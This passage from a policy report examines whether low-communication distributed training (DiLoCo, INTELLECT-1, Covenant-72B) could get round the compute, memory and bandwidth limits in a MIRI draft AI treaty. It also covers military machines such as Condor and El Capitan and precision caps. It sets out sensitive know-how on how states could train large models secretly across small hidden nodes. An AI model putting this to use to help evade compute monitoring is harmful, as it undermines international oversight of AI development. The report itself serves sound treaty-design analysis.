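3. Each group works out how far its copy has moved, θ − θₘ, and the groups average these differences. With M groups, the average is Δ = (1/M) Σ (θ − θₘ).
4. An "outer" update applies Δ to θ, and every group starts the next round from the result.

The simplest outer update subtracts Δ from θ, which gives the plain average of all the copies. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding momentum, which carries forward part of the movement from earlier rounds, produces a much better model. The groups communicate once every H steps instead of at every step, so total traffic falls by a factor of H.

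The drawback is that the copies drift apart between exchanges. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, compares training to a descent through a landscape where lower ground means fewer errors. If two copies go down neighbouring valleys, their average may lie on the hill between them and make more errors than either copy.

Later versions also spread the traffic over time. In Streaming DiLoCo, the groups divide the model into fragments and exchange one fragment at a time while training continues. A capped link therefore only has to handle the average traffic, rather than a burst containing the whole model.

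### A worked example

Suppose several sets of 16 H100s jointly train a 60-billion-parameter model, and each set has a 25-gigabit-per-second link, the speed at which the MIRI draft starts to count separate machines as one cluster. At two bytes per parameter, the model is 120 gigabytes. Sending it takes about 38 seconds, and a full exchange, out and back, takes about 77.

At the computing speed the MIRI draft assumes, one set takes about 57 seconds to complete a training step on 2.5 million tokens. Exchanging data between sets takes another 77 seconds, so each step takes 134 seconds if the sets exchange data after every step. Exchanging data only once every 100 steps adds about 1.3% to the total time, so the 25-gigabit threshold is no obstacle to training with DiLoCo.

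With streaming, an even slower link would be enough. Sending 120 gigabytes over the 95 minutes that 100 steps take requires only about 170 megabits a second in each direction, which a good home connection can provide even if the data isn't compressed.

### What developers have trained this way

The first DiLoCo experiments used models of up to 400 million parameters, tiny by current standards. *OpenDiLoCo* (2024) extended the method to 1.1 billion parameters, with 500 steps between exchanges. In one of its comparisons, four groups that averaged every 125 steps produced a model with a perplexity (a measure of error in predicting text) of 10.76, slightly worse than the 10.52 from ordinary training on the same amount of data.

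Jaghouar and colleagues trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, in late 2024 on up to 112 H100s. The chips were in up to 14 groups of eight on three continents, connected by links of 0.5 to 4 gigabits a second. Each group trained for 100 steps, or about 38 minutes, before exchanging the changes in its weights with the others. Exchanging once every 100 steps, and sending 8-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, reduced traffic 400-fold. When all the groups were in the United States, exchanges took a median of 103 seconds and the chips spent 96% of their time computing. When the groups were spread around the world, the median was 469 seconds and the chips spent 83% of their time computing.

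The largest run as of May 2026, according to Rahman, was Covenant-72B, which has about 72 billion parameters. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training the model on 1.1 trillion tokens with up to 20 groups of eight B200s, a newer Nvidia chip. Each group computed for 20 minutes, or 30 steps, and then sent only the largest 1/64 of its changes to the model, rounded to two bits each, which made each update 146 times smaller. It added the rest to later updates. Exchanges took 70 seconds on average, so the chips were computing about 94.5% of the time.

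Lidin and colleagues report link speeds of at most 500 megabits a second for downloads and 110 for uploads, which are hard to reconcile with exchanges of 70 seconds. Each compressed update is about two gigabytes, so at those speeds a group would need more than two minutes to upload its own and ten minutes to download those of the 19 other groups. Perhaps the limits applied to each chip rather than each group. Even if they applied to each group, the groups would have spent about 60% of their time computing, so slow links would not have prevented the run.

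Google has tested the approach under more controlled conditions. Douillard and colleagues trained pairs of models with up to 9 billion parameters, one in the ordinary way and the other with eight groups that communicated about a hundred times less. A 5-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks with the new method and 70.1 with the ordinary one. The researchers also found comparable results for small mixture-of-experts models. Google DeepMind (2026) reports using the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second.

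These runs used far less compute than frontier training. Rahman cites an estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Covenant-72B took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about 140 times less. INTELLECT-1 took about 6 × 10^22, or 1,100 times less, and Google's 5-billion-parameter model took about half as much as INTELLECT-1. Under the MIRI draft, all three runs would have needed approval, but none would have reached the 10^24 FLOP threshold above which training is prohibited.

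The evidence on quality is also weaker at the larger sizes, because nobody has published a direct comparison at 70 billion parameters. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on nearly twice as many tokens. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that differences in data and training recipes make the comparison imperfect.

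Some evidence suggests that the method works better on larger models. Rahman cites a 2025 scaling study by Charles and colleagues, which found that the losses from infrequent averaging shrink as models grow, and Douillard and colleagues see the same trend in their models. *Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo* (2025) tested another variant on models from 35 million to 4 billion parameters. All of these models are small compared with frontier models, so the trend may not continue.

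### Why memory is harder to get around

DiLoCo reduces traffic between groups, but each group still has to hold a complete copy of the model while training it. If training takes 16 bytes per parameter, a group of 16 H100s, with 1,280 gigabytes of memory, can train a model of about 80 billion parameters. The same group could run a finished model of 640 billion parameters at two bytes each. Adding groups provides more computation but does not make room for a larger model.

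This limits how much useful training the sets can do together. By a common rule of thumb, a given amount of computation produces the best model at about 20 training tokens per parameter. A model with 80 billion parameters would therefore use 1.6 trillion tokens and about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Developers often train well beyond this point because a smaller model is cheaper to run, but each further token helps less. A run of 10^26 FLOP would ideally train a model of about 900 billion parameters, which would need the memory of 12 such sets.

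A memory limit would restrict mixture-of-experts models more, because every expert has to be in memory even though each token uses only a few. At 16 bytes each, DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters would take up about 10.7 terabytes, which would not fit in the combined memory of eight sets. The limit would therefore take away one of the main ways DeepSeek reduced computation.

A developer can use pipeline parallelism to split a model across several sets, each holding some of its layers. The sets must pass intermediate results to one another for every batch of data, which brings back the frequent traffic that DiLoCo avoids. Developers can compress these results as well, but the compression errors accumulate from one set to the next. In Rahman's conservative case, splitting a model across eight sets wastes 44% of the computation.

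The limit of 80 billion parameters is approximate. Rahman fits 91 billion into the same memory, at about 14 bytes each. INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B both kept some of the data structures used in training in the servers' ordinary memory, which the MIRI draft does not count. An inspector who relied on a memory limit would have to count all the memory in each server.

### Rahman's simulation

Rahman, who works at MIRI, built a simulator to estimate how much training a developer could do with many small clusters, or nodes, each below the draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. It assumes the nodes communicate over ordinary internet connections of 100 megabits a second with a delay of 100 milliseconds. The simulator starts with the operations the chips would perform and subtracts losses for infrequent averaging, compression and differences between copies of the model. Those differences usually cause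 by far the largest loss. The simulator applies a further penalty if the model is too small for the amount of training.

Rahman caps a training run at about two years. A longer run makes little sense if a competitor can start later, with better chips, better methods and more money, and still finish first. The maximum sensible length is one divided by the combined growth rate of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending, which is four and a half months at current rates. A treaty that slowed this growth would therefore give a violator more time to train. Rahman assumes that a treaty would slow growth to 6% a year for hardware, 50% for software and 3% for spending, which gives 740 days.

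The table shows the cheapest configurations the simulator found. The last column gives the size of an ordinary, well-proportioned training run that would produce an equally good model.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Nodes | Chips | Hardware cost | Equivalent ordinary run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | 32 H100s | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | 544 GH200s | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
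| 3.8 × 10^25 (as for Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | 31,250 A100s | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | 75,296 H100s | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

Rahman concludes that developers could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold using hardware below every proposed monitoring threshold. Links between sites matter little for the MIRI threshold of 10^24 FLOP, because a single set of 16 H100s could almost reach it in two years. The result for 10^25 FLOP is more significant, because the $31 million cost is trivial for a defence ministry.

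At the top of the range, caps appear more effective in the simulation than that conclusion suggests. If 75,296 H100s worked as one machine at 40% of their 8-bit peak, they would perform about 3.8 × 10^27 operations in two years. In the simulation they achieve the equivalent of 10^26, less than 3% of that. The 544 GH200s in the second row achieve about 37% of what they could as one machine. About 2,000 H100s could reach 10^26 FLOP in two years if nothing limited their links or memory, so the simulated limits raise the number needed almost fortyfold.

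The resulting model would also be worse than its training compute suggests. The largest configuration would produce a model about as good as an ordinary training run of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is the estimate Rahman cites for GPT-4, released in 2023. Better algorithms would make it more capable than GPT-4, but it would probably not match a 2026 frontier model. Rahman considers the penalty for training a small model on excess data too harsh when the excess is modest, but this model would use 51 times the ideal amount of data for its size.

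These estimates extrapolate far beyond the experiments they are based on. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, then applied them to models 10 to 300 times larger, with up to 250 times as many copies. He regards the finding that distributed training can cross the thresholds as robust, but the exact values above 10^26 FLOP as substantially uncertain. The largest configurations also rely on pipeline parallelism over the internet, which he says is particularly sensitive to the assumptions.

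Covenant-72B gives Rahman's estimates some support, because its compression worked far better than he had originally assumed. But it doesn't quite demonstrate training below the MIRI draft's limit, because the draft would have required every group in the run to register. By Rahman's figures for Nvidia chips of that generation, each group's eight B200s amount to about 18 H100-equivalents, with roughly 1,500 gigabytes of memory.

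### The April 2026 memory amendment

MIRI changed its draft because of this work. The original version, from November 2025, defined a covered cluster by its computing capacity alone. Fifty A100s have slightly less capacity than 16 H100s but can have 4,000 gigabytes of memory, over three times as much. An operator could have used them to train a model of about 240 billion parameters without having to declare the cluster.

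In April 2026 MIRI added the limit of 1,280 gigabytes. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) claims that with this change, secretly training a frontier-scale model costs nearly twice as much and requires five times as many nodes. Rahman's paper the following month estimates a smaller cost increase, roughly 50% for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, but still about five times as many nodes for equal quality.

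For a hidden network, the number of nodes probably matters more than their cost, because each node needs a building, equipment and technicians who might reveal the network. A military pool already has all of these in one place, so needing more nodes would hinder it less. The amendment also does not affect Rahman's configuration for 10^26 FLOP, whose nodes of 16 H100s have exactly the permitted amount of memory.

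### How slow a link would have to be

Rahman also varied the speed of the links. These are the cheapest configurations he found for a run of 10^25 FLOP:

| Link at each node | Nodes | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit/s | 16 | $13 million |
| 300 megabits/s | 23 | $19 million |
| 100 megabits/s | 34 | $31 million |
| 30 megabits/s | 168 | $119 million |
| 10 megabits/s | 3,082 | $2.8 billion |

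Reducing the speed from a gigabit to 100 megabits a second slightly more than doubles the cost, but reducing it again to 10 megabits multiplies the cost by about 90. This comparison slightly exaggerates the effect, because the configuration at 10 megabits trains a larger and better model. A cap would have to be below about 30 megabits a second for each set of 16 chips to be a serious obstacle.

A rough calculation for the 60-billion-parameter model gives the same range. With the compression that Lidin and colleagues used, an update would shrink to about 1.6 gigabytes. If the sets exchanged updates every 100 steps, each would need a link of only 2.3 megabits a second in each direction. But that assumes each set processes 2.5 million tokens per step, which becomes wasteful when many sets take part. With the smaller batches used for Covenant-72B, about 390,000 tokens per group, each step would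 take nine seconds and the link would need about 15 megabits a second. Nobody has tested this compression with exchanges every 100 steps on a model of that size, so it might reduce the model's quality somewhat.

The one-megabit limit in Scher and Thiergart's example would slow training on a set of 16 chips by a factor of between two and 15. Scher and Thiergart considered sets of 128 chips, which finish each step eight times faster and so need eight times the bandwidth to keep up. The same limit would slow training on those sets by a factor of roughly 18 to 120. A treaty should therefore cap bandwidth in proportion to each set's computing power instead of applying one figure to every link.

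The cap would have to be about 125 kilobits a second to slow a set of 16 chips as much as a set of 128. That would still be enough for text, since sixteen H100s running Llama 3.1 405B generate about 1,000 tokens a second, or around 32 kilobits a second. But loading a 120-gigabyte model would take about three months, so the ministry would have to bring in new models on disks or over the occasional fast connection that Scher and Thiergart suggest.

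### Reinforcement learning

Everything so far concerns pre-training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Reasoning models then go through reinforcement learning, in which they learn from their own scored answers. Much of the computation in this stage is inference, which generates those answers.

This kind of work is easy to divide between capped sets. Each set can hold a finished copy of the model and generate answers without contacting the others. It then sends text and scores to a single set that does the training. This traffic is no heavier than ordinary use of the model, so a cap that lets analysts use a chatbot also allows this work.

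Slow links would still delay the updated parameters that the training set has to send to all the others. For the 60-billion-parameter model, this would take 11 days over a one-megabit link. Compression like that used for Covenant-72B could reduce this to under four hours if it worked as well here. Until the update arrived, the other sets would generate answers with an outdated version of the model, and it is uncertain how much that would harm the result. Rahman assumes that reinforcement learning adapts to scattered hardware more easily than pre-training does, but he did not simulate it.

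Memory still limits the set that does the training. Sixteen H100s could not train a model with 400 billion parameters unless they updated only a small part of it. If a model fits, a single set could perform 10^23 FLOP of further training on it in about 72 days with no outside connection. That is the most the MIRI draft allows for models that predate the agreement.

A defence ministry would have good reason to choose this route, because the exemption exists to let it run capable models. It would already have models that someone else had pre-trained and would need only to improve them. A bandwidth cap would do little to stop that, and the main limit would be the total computation in the pool.

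### Hidden networks and declared halls

Rahman does not recommend bandwidth caps. He expects them to have little effect against a state and to impose an extreme burden on everyone else. In his scenario, cheats hide their nodes among ordinary internet customers, so a government would have to slow the public's connections to reach them. He also doubts that monitoring internet traffic would help. Ansari says that software for recognising AI training from power and network data becomes less accurate when the work is spread across several providers. Rahman has more confidence in tracking chips, rewarding whistleblowers, limiting memory and inspecting suspected sites at short notice.

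By contrast, inspectors know where a declared military hall is, and the agreement can specify every cable in it without affecting anyone's home internet. Rahman himself thinks fixed sets would directly block the communication DiLoCo needs, though no current chip has them. His objection to bandwidth caps therefore applies only to relying on them outside the declared pool.

Inspectors in the hall would have to check every route out of a set of AI chips, including those through ordinary servers. In the system that Douillard and colleagues built, the computer that averages the updates has no accelerators, so an inspector who checked only the links between AI chips would miss it.

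The agreement could also limit the number of chips in the pool. A pool with fewer than about 2,000 H100s could not reach 10^26 FLOP in two years even with perfect links. Keeping a larger pool below that total would depend on the bandwidth and memory caps, and therefore on forecasts like Rahman's. A limit of 2,000 chips would be severe for a large defence ministry, and *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) warns that states may not even let others track the chips in their sensitive military data centres.

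The MIRI draft's restrictions on distributed training research, which Barnett also supports, would be hard to enforce because the research has ordinary commercial uses. Google developed its latest distributed training method mainly to keep training going when chips fail. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips, the method kept 88% of the cluster's time productive, compared with 58% for the best conventional approach.

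The traffic required for training across slow links has fallen fast enough to matter for a treaty. In late 2024, INTELLECT-1 reduced traffic by a factor of 400. About 16 months later, Covenant-72B reduced it by a factor of nearly 4,400 by exchanging data only once every 30 training steps and compressing it 146-fold. Two runs do not establish a trend, but if traffic kept falling elevenfold every 16 months, a cap that slowed training a hundredfold when the treaty was signed would stop slowing it in less than three years.

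## Two military supercomputers: the PlayStation cluster and El Capitan

Caps on links and cluster size also slow work unrelated to training AI, and armed forces do a lot of it. How much a job slows depends mostly on whether it divides into pieces that can run separately. Two American machines are near opposite extremes. The Air Force's Condor Cluster, completed in 2010, turned radar echoes into pictures on PlayStation 3 game consoles joined by ordinary network cables. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, simulates nuclear weapons on more than 44,000 chips that exchange data constantly.

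### A supercomputer built from game consoles

Sony sold the PlayStation 3 cheaply because it expected to earn royalties on games. That made the console a bargain for buyers who only wanted the processor (Milian, 2010, *Is the Air Force's Playstation 3 supercomputer program on its last life?*). The Air Force Research Laboratory in Rome, New York, linked 336 consoles as a trial and then signed a $663,000 contract for 1,700 more, at about $390 each.

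*Integration, Development and Performance of the 500 TFLOPS Heterogeneous Cluster (Condor)* (Barnell, Wu and Linderman, 2012) describes a machine with 1,716 consoles in groups of 22, each group attached to a server with two graphics processors. Condor cost about $2 million. Condor's director, Mark Barnell, estimated that the cheapest comparable supercomputers cost $50 million to $80 million, according to *PlayStation 3 supercomputer can read, correct input* (Graham, 2010).

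Condor's peak speed was about 500 trillion operations a second, mostly in 32-bit arithmetic. Barnell (2011), in *Integration, Development and Results of the 500 TeraFlop Heterogeneous Cluster (Condor)*, attributes 263 trillion of these to the consoles. A single H100 has about twice Condor's peak speed, though only in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% of its peak, Condor would have taken about 158 years to perform 10^24 FLOP.

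Each console had only 256 megabytes of memory and a single gigabit network port (Linderman, 2010, *Architectural Considerations for a 500 TFLOPS Heterogeneous HPC*). Barnell told Graham that the laboratory had chosen the hardware to match its applications, which included radar surveillance of city-sized areas, identifying objects in space, and reading damaged documents. To read a document, the consoles ran a neural network that recognised individual characters, and the servers then worked out missing letters and words from context. Barnell claimed that the system read 20 pages a second with 99.9% accuracy when 20% to 30% of the characters were removed.

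### Why radar images divide into pieces

The radar work used synthetic aperture imaging. An aircraft sends out pulses as it flies past an area, and a computer combines the echoes as if a single antenna had stretched along the whole flight path. Condor combined them using backprojection. For each pixel, this method calculates the distance from the aircraft to the corresponding spot on the ground at each pulse, looks up the echo from that distance, and adds up the results.

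No pixel depends on any other, so a computer can process them in any order and on any number of processors. Barnell and colleagues divided one image into 12,408 blocks of 32 by 32 pixels and distributed them among the consoles' processor cores. A core needed only about 80 of the roughly 32,000 distance readings in each pulse, so the work fitted into little memory. Document reading was just as easy to divide, because different groups of consoles could process different pages, and the consoles in a group could process different characters.

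A strict limit on cluster size would still allow this kind of work. In 2007, eight consoles and a server aboard an aircraft processed images of a 1.5-kilometre spot. Linderman estimated that a 40-kilometre spot would need 350 trillion operations a second. Sixteen H100s, the most that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, could probably provide that.

A tight bandwidth cap is harder to accommodate, because the radar data still has to reach the chips. Barnell and colleagues calculated that a five-kilometre image would occupy 1,664 consoles, each needing 32 megabytes of data every 21 seconds. That is about 12 megabits a second per console and 20 gigabits a second in total, though some of this was probably the same data sent to several consoles. The one-megabit limit in Scher and Thiergart's example, meant for a set of 128 modern accelerators, would have been too low for even one PlayStation.

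Negotiators could allow a fast link between a radar receiver and a set of chips, but inspectors would have to check that it did not lead to another set of chips. Restricting only outgoing traffic would not solve the problem either, because the finished pictures are also large. In a test with 256 consoles, each received 8.4 megabytes a second and sent 6.

Condor also provides early evidence that slow links do not prevent the arithmetic AI training needs, which is mostly multiplying matrices (tables of numbers). Linderman reports that consoles on gigabit links reached over 80% of their peak speed when multiplying very large matrices. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about 2n³ operations but involves only 3n² numbers, counting the result. Doubling n therefore doubles the arithmetic for each number that crosses the network, so a chip multiplying large enough matrices can tolerate a slow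 connection. The consoles also stored part of the data on their own disks.

### How Sony's update affected the cluster

Condor ran on Linux, which PlayStation 3 owners could originally install through a feature called "Other OS". In late March 2010, Sony's *PS3 Firmware (v3.21) Update* (2010) announced that new firmware would remove the feature from 1 April because of "security concerns". Owners who refused the update would lose access to online play and to any games or films that required the new firmware. Sony had already left the feature out of the slimmer model it launched in September 2009.

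The laboratory lost nothing by refusing the update, since its consoles did not connect to Sony's network. However, Techdirt's *Air Force PS3 Supercomputer Screwed By Sony Killing Off Linux Support* (2010) quotes the laboratory's complaint that the change would "make it difficult to replace systems that break or fail". Consoles sent to Sony for repair came back with the new firmware, and Milian noted that new ones would also ship with it. The laboratory still opened Condor that December, eight months after the update.

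A regulator tightening a firmware cap on military accelerators would face the same situation. Secret computers are usually cut off from outside networks, so an update reaches them only if the operator installs it. The treaty would have to require the operator to install updates and let inspectors check the firmware version. Waiting for old chips to fail would be slow. If a tenth of the remaining old chips failed each year and every replacement had the tighter cap, more than half of the originals would still be running after six years.

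### Why a weapons simulation needs fast links

Lockwood's *El Capitan* reports that the machine has 11,136 servers with four AMD MI300A chips each, or 44,544 chips. A fast network called Slingshot-11 connects them. Tom's Hardware's *AMD-powered El Capitan is now the world's fastest supercomputer with 1.7 exaflops* gives its memory as 5.4 petabytes. El Capitan belongs to the US nuclear weapons programme. Livermore Chamber of Commerce's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's El Capitan verified as the world's fastest supercomputer* (2025) describes it as the first exascale system (one that exceeds 10^18 operations a second) dedicated to national security. The United States no longer tests nuclear weapons by exploding them, so its laboratories use simulations to judge whether ageing warheads would still work.

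A simulation of this type divides the weapon into millions or billions of small cells, each with a pressure, a temperature, a velocity and so on. The computer repeatedly advances all these values by a tiny interval of time. What happens in a cell depends on its neighbours, so each chip, which holds one block of cells, needs the latest values from the edges of the neighbouring blocks before it can take the next step.

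These numbers are invented but plausible. Suppose each chip holds a cube of 500 by 500 by 500 cells, with 20 quantities per cell at eight bytes each. The cube takes up 20 gigabytes, and the outermost layer on each of its six faces takes up 40 megabytes, so a chip sends about 240 megabytes per step. This takes a hundredth of a second on a link of 25 gigabytes a second. If the arithmetic takes a fifth of a second, the exchange adds about 5%, and a million steps would take about two and a half days.

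Now suppose the same chips are divided into fixed sets of 128, with a link of one megabit a second between sets. If each set is a block of 8 by 4 by 4 chips, it has 160 chip faces on its outer surface, and 6.4 gigabytes have to cross the slow link at every step. That transfer takes about 14 hours, so the million steps would take more than 1,600 years.

A simulation cannot tolerate slow links the way low-communication training can. Training can end at any set of parameters that works well, so some drift between copies of the model is harmless, but a simulation has to follow one sequence of physical events. If a shock wave reached the edge of one block and the chip simulating the next block did not receive that data for a hundred steps, the result would be wrong. Many simulations also have to solve for some quantity across the whole volume at every step, so every chip waits for the slowest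 message. A bandwidth cap would therefore harm the permitted work at Livermore more than it would harm a prohibited training run.

The laboratory could keep each simulation inside one set, but El Capitan would then become 348 separate machines, each with 128 chips and about 16 terabytes of memory. The largest simulation would have 1/348 as many cells, making it about seven times coarser in each of the three dimensions. A profile of the machine, also titled *El Capitan*, gives Livermore's estimate that it is roughly 22 times as capable as Sierra, the laboratory's previous flagship. By that estimate, one capped set would have about a sixteenth of Sierra's capability.

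Some of the work could continue. Laboratories often repeat a simulation with slightly different inputs to find out how uncertain the result is, and each run is independent of the others, as the calculations for Condor's pixels were. But each run would have to fit on a single set. Under the MIRI draft's limit of 1,280 gigabytes of memory, only two of El Capitan's servers could work together without monitoring.

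### Why it needs 64-bit arithmetic

A computer rounds every result to a fixed number of digits. A 64-bit number keeps about 16 decimal digits, a 32-bit number about seven, and a 16-bit number only two or three, depending on the format. Rounding matters in a simulation because each step starts from the rounded results of the one before.

A simulation might include a cell at 10,000 degrees that warms by 0.0001 degrees per step. Near 10,000, the closest 32-bit numbers are almost 0.001 apart, so the computer rounds the increase away every time. After a million steps the cell should be 100 degrees hotter, but the simulation still has it at 10,000. In 64-bit arithmetic the error would be negligible.

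Training has a similar problem with small corrections to the parameters. Developers typically solve it by storing the parameters at higher precision while doing most of the multiplications in 16 or 8 bits. The errors in those multiplications tend to behave like random noise, which training tolerates well, but in a simulation they would change the simulated physics.

Radar processing falls between the two. The PlayStation was about ten times as fast in 32-bit arithmetic as in 64-bit, so Barnell and colleagues did most of the calculation in 32 bits. The distance from the aircraft to the ground still needed a 64-bit calculation, because the radar's wavelength was only about three centimetres. They rejected one quicker approximation of that distance because it was accurate to two decimal places and they needed three. A second, which treated the distance as changing at a steady rate between pulses,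 was accurate enough and cut the operations in the innermost loop from 96 to 71.

### What El Capitan could train

AMD built the MI300A for both simulation and AI, so it is good at training models as well as 64-bit physics. AMD lists a peak of 980.6 trillion 16-bit operations a second, just under the H100's. AMD also lists a figure twice as high that assumes structured sparsity, a way of skipping half of the numbers in suitable matrices, but large training runs rarely use this. A table in course materials from DiRAC, a British academic computing facility, gives the same figures.

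By this measure El Capitan amounts to about 44,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% of peak it would perform

44,544 × 980.6 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 1.75 × 10^19 operations a second.

El Capitan would reach 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's prohibition threshold, in about 16 hours, and 10^26 in about 66 days. Training GPT-5 would take about 44 days, by the estimate Rahman cites. Using 8-bit arithmetic could halve these times. Memory would not be an obstacle, because training a trillion-parameter model takes about 16 terabytes, or 0.3% of the machine's memory.

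The 40% figure is an assumption, and engineers would need time to reach it on a machine set up for other work. Even at 10%, El Capitan would pass 10^24 FLOP in under three days. A government could fit a run of that size between simulations, in a building whose work it has good reason to keep secret. Weapons designers would be among the last people to accept workload inspection, but an agreement that exempted El Capitan without any cap would exempt one of the most capable training machines any state is known to own.

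### Switching off low-precision arithmetic

The MIRI draft would allow its inspectorate to restrict numerical precision, which suits a weapons laboratory much better than a limit on network links. El Capitan could keep its network, memory and speed in 64-bit arithmetic, but lose the circuits that multiply matrices quickly in low precision.

AMD's figures for the MI300A show how much training speed would remain:

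| Arithmetic | Peak speed per chip (trillion operations/s) |
|---|---|
| 8-bit matrix | 1,961 |
| 16-bit matrix | 981 |
| TF32 matrix | 490 |
| 32-bit matrix or vector | 123 |
| 64-bit matrix | 123 |
| 64-bit vector | 61 |

A treaty that banned fast arithmetic "below 32 bits" might leave a loophole for the TF32 format. Programs store TF32 numbers in 32 bits, but the chip uses only some of their digits when it multiplies them. With TF32 still available, training would run at half the 16-bit speed. The cap would also have to cover 8-bit integers, which the chip multiplies as fast as 8-bit floating-point numbers.

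With all of these formats disabled, a developer would have to train in 32-bit arithmetic, at one-eighth of the 16-bit speed. El Capitan's times, again at 40% of peak, would be:

| Size of run (FLOP) | 8-bit | 16-bit | 32-bit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 8 hours | 16 hours | 5.3 days |
| 10^25 | 3.3 days | 6.6 days | 53 days |
| 10^26 | 33 days | 66 days | 530 days |

The slowdown might be smaller in practice. Chips that calculate more slowly need data less quickly, even though 32-bit numbers take up twice the space of 16-bit ones, so the chips might spend more of their time computing instead of waiting for the links and memory.

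El Capitan is so large that it would break the MIRI limit within a week even if training ran eight times slower, or 16 times slower for a developer who would have trained in 8 bits. It would reach 10^26 FLOP in under a year and a half, within the two years that Rahman considers the longest sensible run under a treaty.

Negotiators could not ask for much more, because the remaining speed comes from the 64-bit circuits that the laboratory needs. Those circuits can also train a model, though inefficiently, so any computer fast enough for the largest weapons simulations will have some capacity to train, whatever its designers leave out. El Capitan set its first official speed record, 1.742 × 10^18 operations a second, on a standard test that uses 64-bit arithmetic. If it could sustain that speed in training, it would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 664 days.

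A precision cap therefore also needs a limit on the number of chips. At 40% of peak, about 32,000 capped MI300As would take two years to reach 10^26 FLOP. Keeping El Capitan below that total over the same period would mean removing a little over a quarter of its chips. For 10^25 FLOP the limit would be about 3,200 chips, and for 10^24 about 320, which is less than 1% of the machine. The two limits together are workable under a treaty that bans only the largest runs, but under one as strict as MIRI's they would leave hardly any capacity for weapons simulation.

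Without the precision cap, roughly 2,000 chips training in 8-bit arithmetic could reach 10^26 FLOP in the same two years. The cap thus lets a laboratory have about 16 times as many chips for the same risk. This is a much better tradeoff than slow links for a laboratory whose simulations have to span thousands of chips.

The cap would still make each of the laboratory's MI300As slightly slower than Nvidia's H20. The chip could generate text for a few users at a reasonable rate, but it would be slow to process long documents. Scientists who want to combine AI models with their simulations would object. They might have to run the models on a separate pool of small fixed sets, and inspectors would then need to make sure that nobody connected that pool to the machine running the simulations.

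### Whether a manufacturer could supply such a chip

Chipmakers already switch off parts of finished chips. The MI300A's graphics processor consists of several small pieces of silicon, and AMD enables only 38 of the 40 compute units on each. HotHardware's *AMD Instinct MI300 Series Architecture Deep Dive Reveal* explains that this increases yield, because AMD can use pieces with a defective unit.

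Switching off whole units would not create a precision cap, however, because every unit does both high- and low-precision arithmetic. AMD rates each compute unit on the MI300X, a sister chip with the same architecture, at 256 operations per clock cycle in 64-bit matrix arithmetic and 2,048 in 16-bit. Disabling a unit therefore removes simulation speed and training speed in equal proportion. AMD would instead have to block the low-precision instructions inside each unit and leave the 64-bit ones working.

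It is unclear whether the company could do this on chips it has already made. Firmware might be able to block the instructions, but it would have the same weakness as Nvidia's mining limiter. A fuse would work only if the chip's design already included one in the right place. No manufacturer appears to sell an accelerator with only its low-precision circuits disabled, probably because those are the circuits AI customers pay for.

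The safest version would omit the circuits. AMD's description of the architecture shows that the MI300A and MI300X combine similar parts in different ways, so AMD might be able to replace only the compute pieces and keep the memory, links and ordinary processor cores. But it would have to design and test the new pieces for a few government laboratories, which would pay much more per chip than they do for a product that AMD also sells to other customers.

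The size of the benefit also depends on the chip. The MI300A is unusually good at 64-bit arithmetic, so disabling everything else slows training only eightfold. Newer classified machines, such as the Mission supercomputer planned at Los Alamos National Laboratory, may have a different balance between 64-bit and low-precision arithmetic. If a chip devotes more of its circuits to low precision, the cap removes more training capacity but also disables more of the hardware the laboratory paid for.

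El Capitan already has 44,544 uncapped chips. A treaty could require the laboratory to replace them, accept a firmware lock that its engineers might be able to remove, or leave the machine outside the exemption until its successor arrives. A weapons laboratory would presumably prefer the firmware lock, but a rival government would have more reason to distrust that option than the other two.

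## Language models on classified networks: what would run on capped hardware

A weapons simulation needs thousands of chips that exchange data at every step, but few other military jobs do. The armed forces are adopting large language models quickly, and most of the work the Pentagon has announced is inference on models that companies have already trained. Capped chips could do much of this inference, though some caps would make it expensive. The Pentagon also wants to do some training of its own.

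### What the Pentagon runs now

On 1 May 2026 the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the War Department) announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to deploy AI on its classified networks. The agreements cover Impact Levels 6 and 7 of the Pentagon's scale for the sensitivity of data in the cloud. Level 6 is for Secret data, and officials generally use level 7 to mean anything more sensitive. The department has not published how many accelerators the deployments will need.

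Some of the hardware belongs to the companies. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only deployment in which the company runs its own safety software and puts no models on devices in the field. *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Oracle operates 10 cloud regions for the US government and its customers and supports Top Secret work. An exempted defence pool would therefore have to include contractors' data centres. OpenAI also requires a new agreement before it serves intelligence agencies such as the NSA, so its Pentagon contract does not show what those agencies need.

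More is public about GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) describes the platform's version of ChatGPT as a tool for document-heavy planning, policy, logistics and administration. In its first five months, 1.3 million people used GenAI.mil, and by September it had more than 2 million users in one week, according to *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026).

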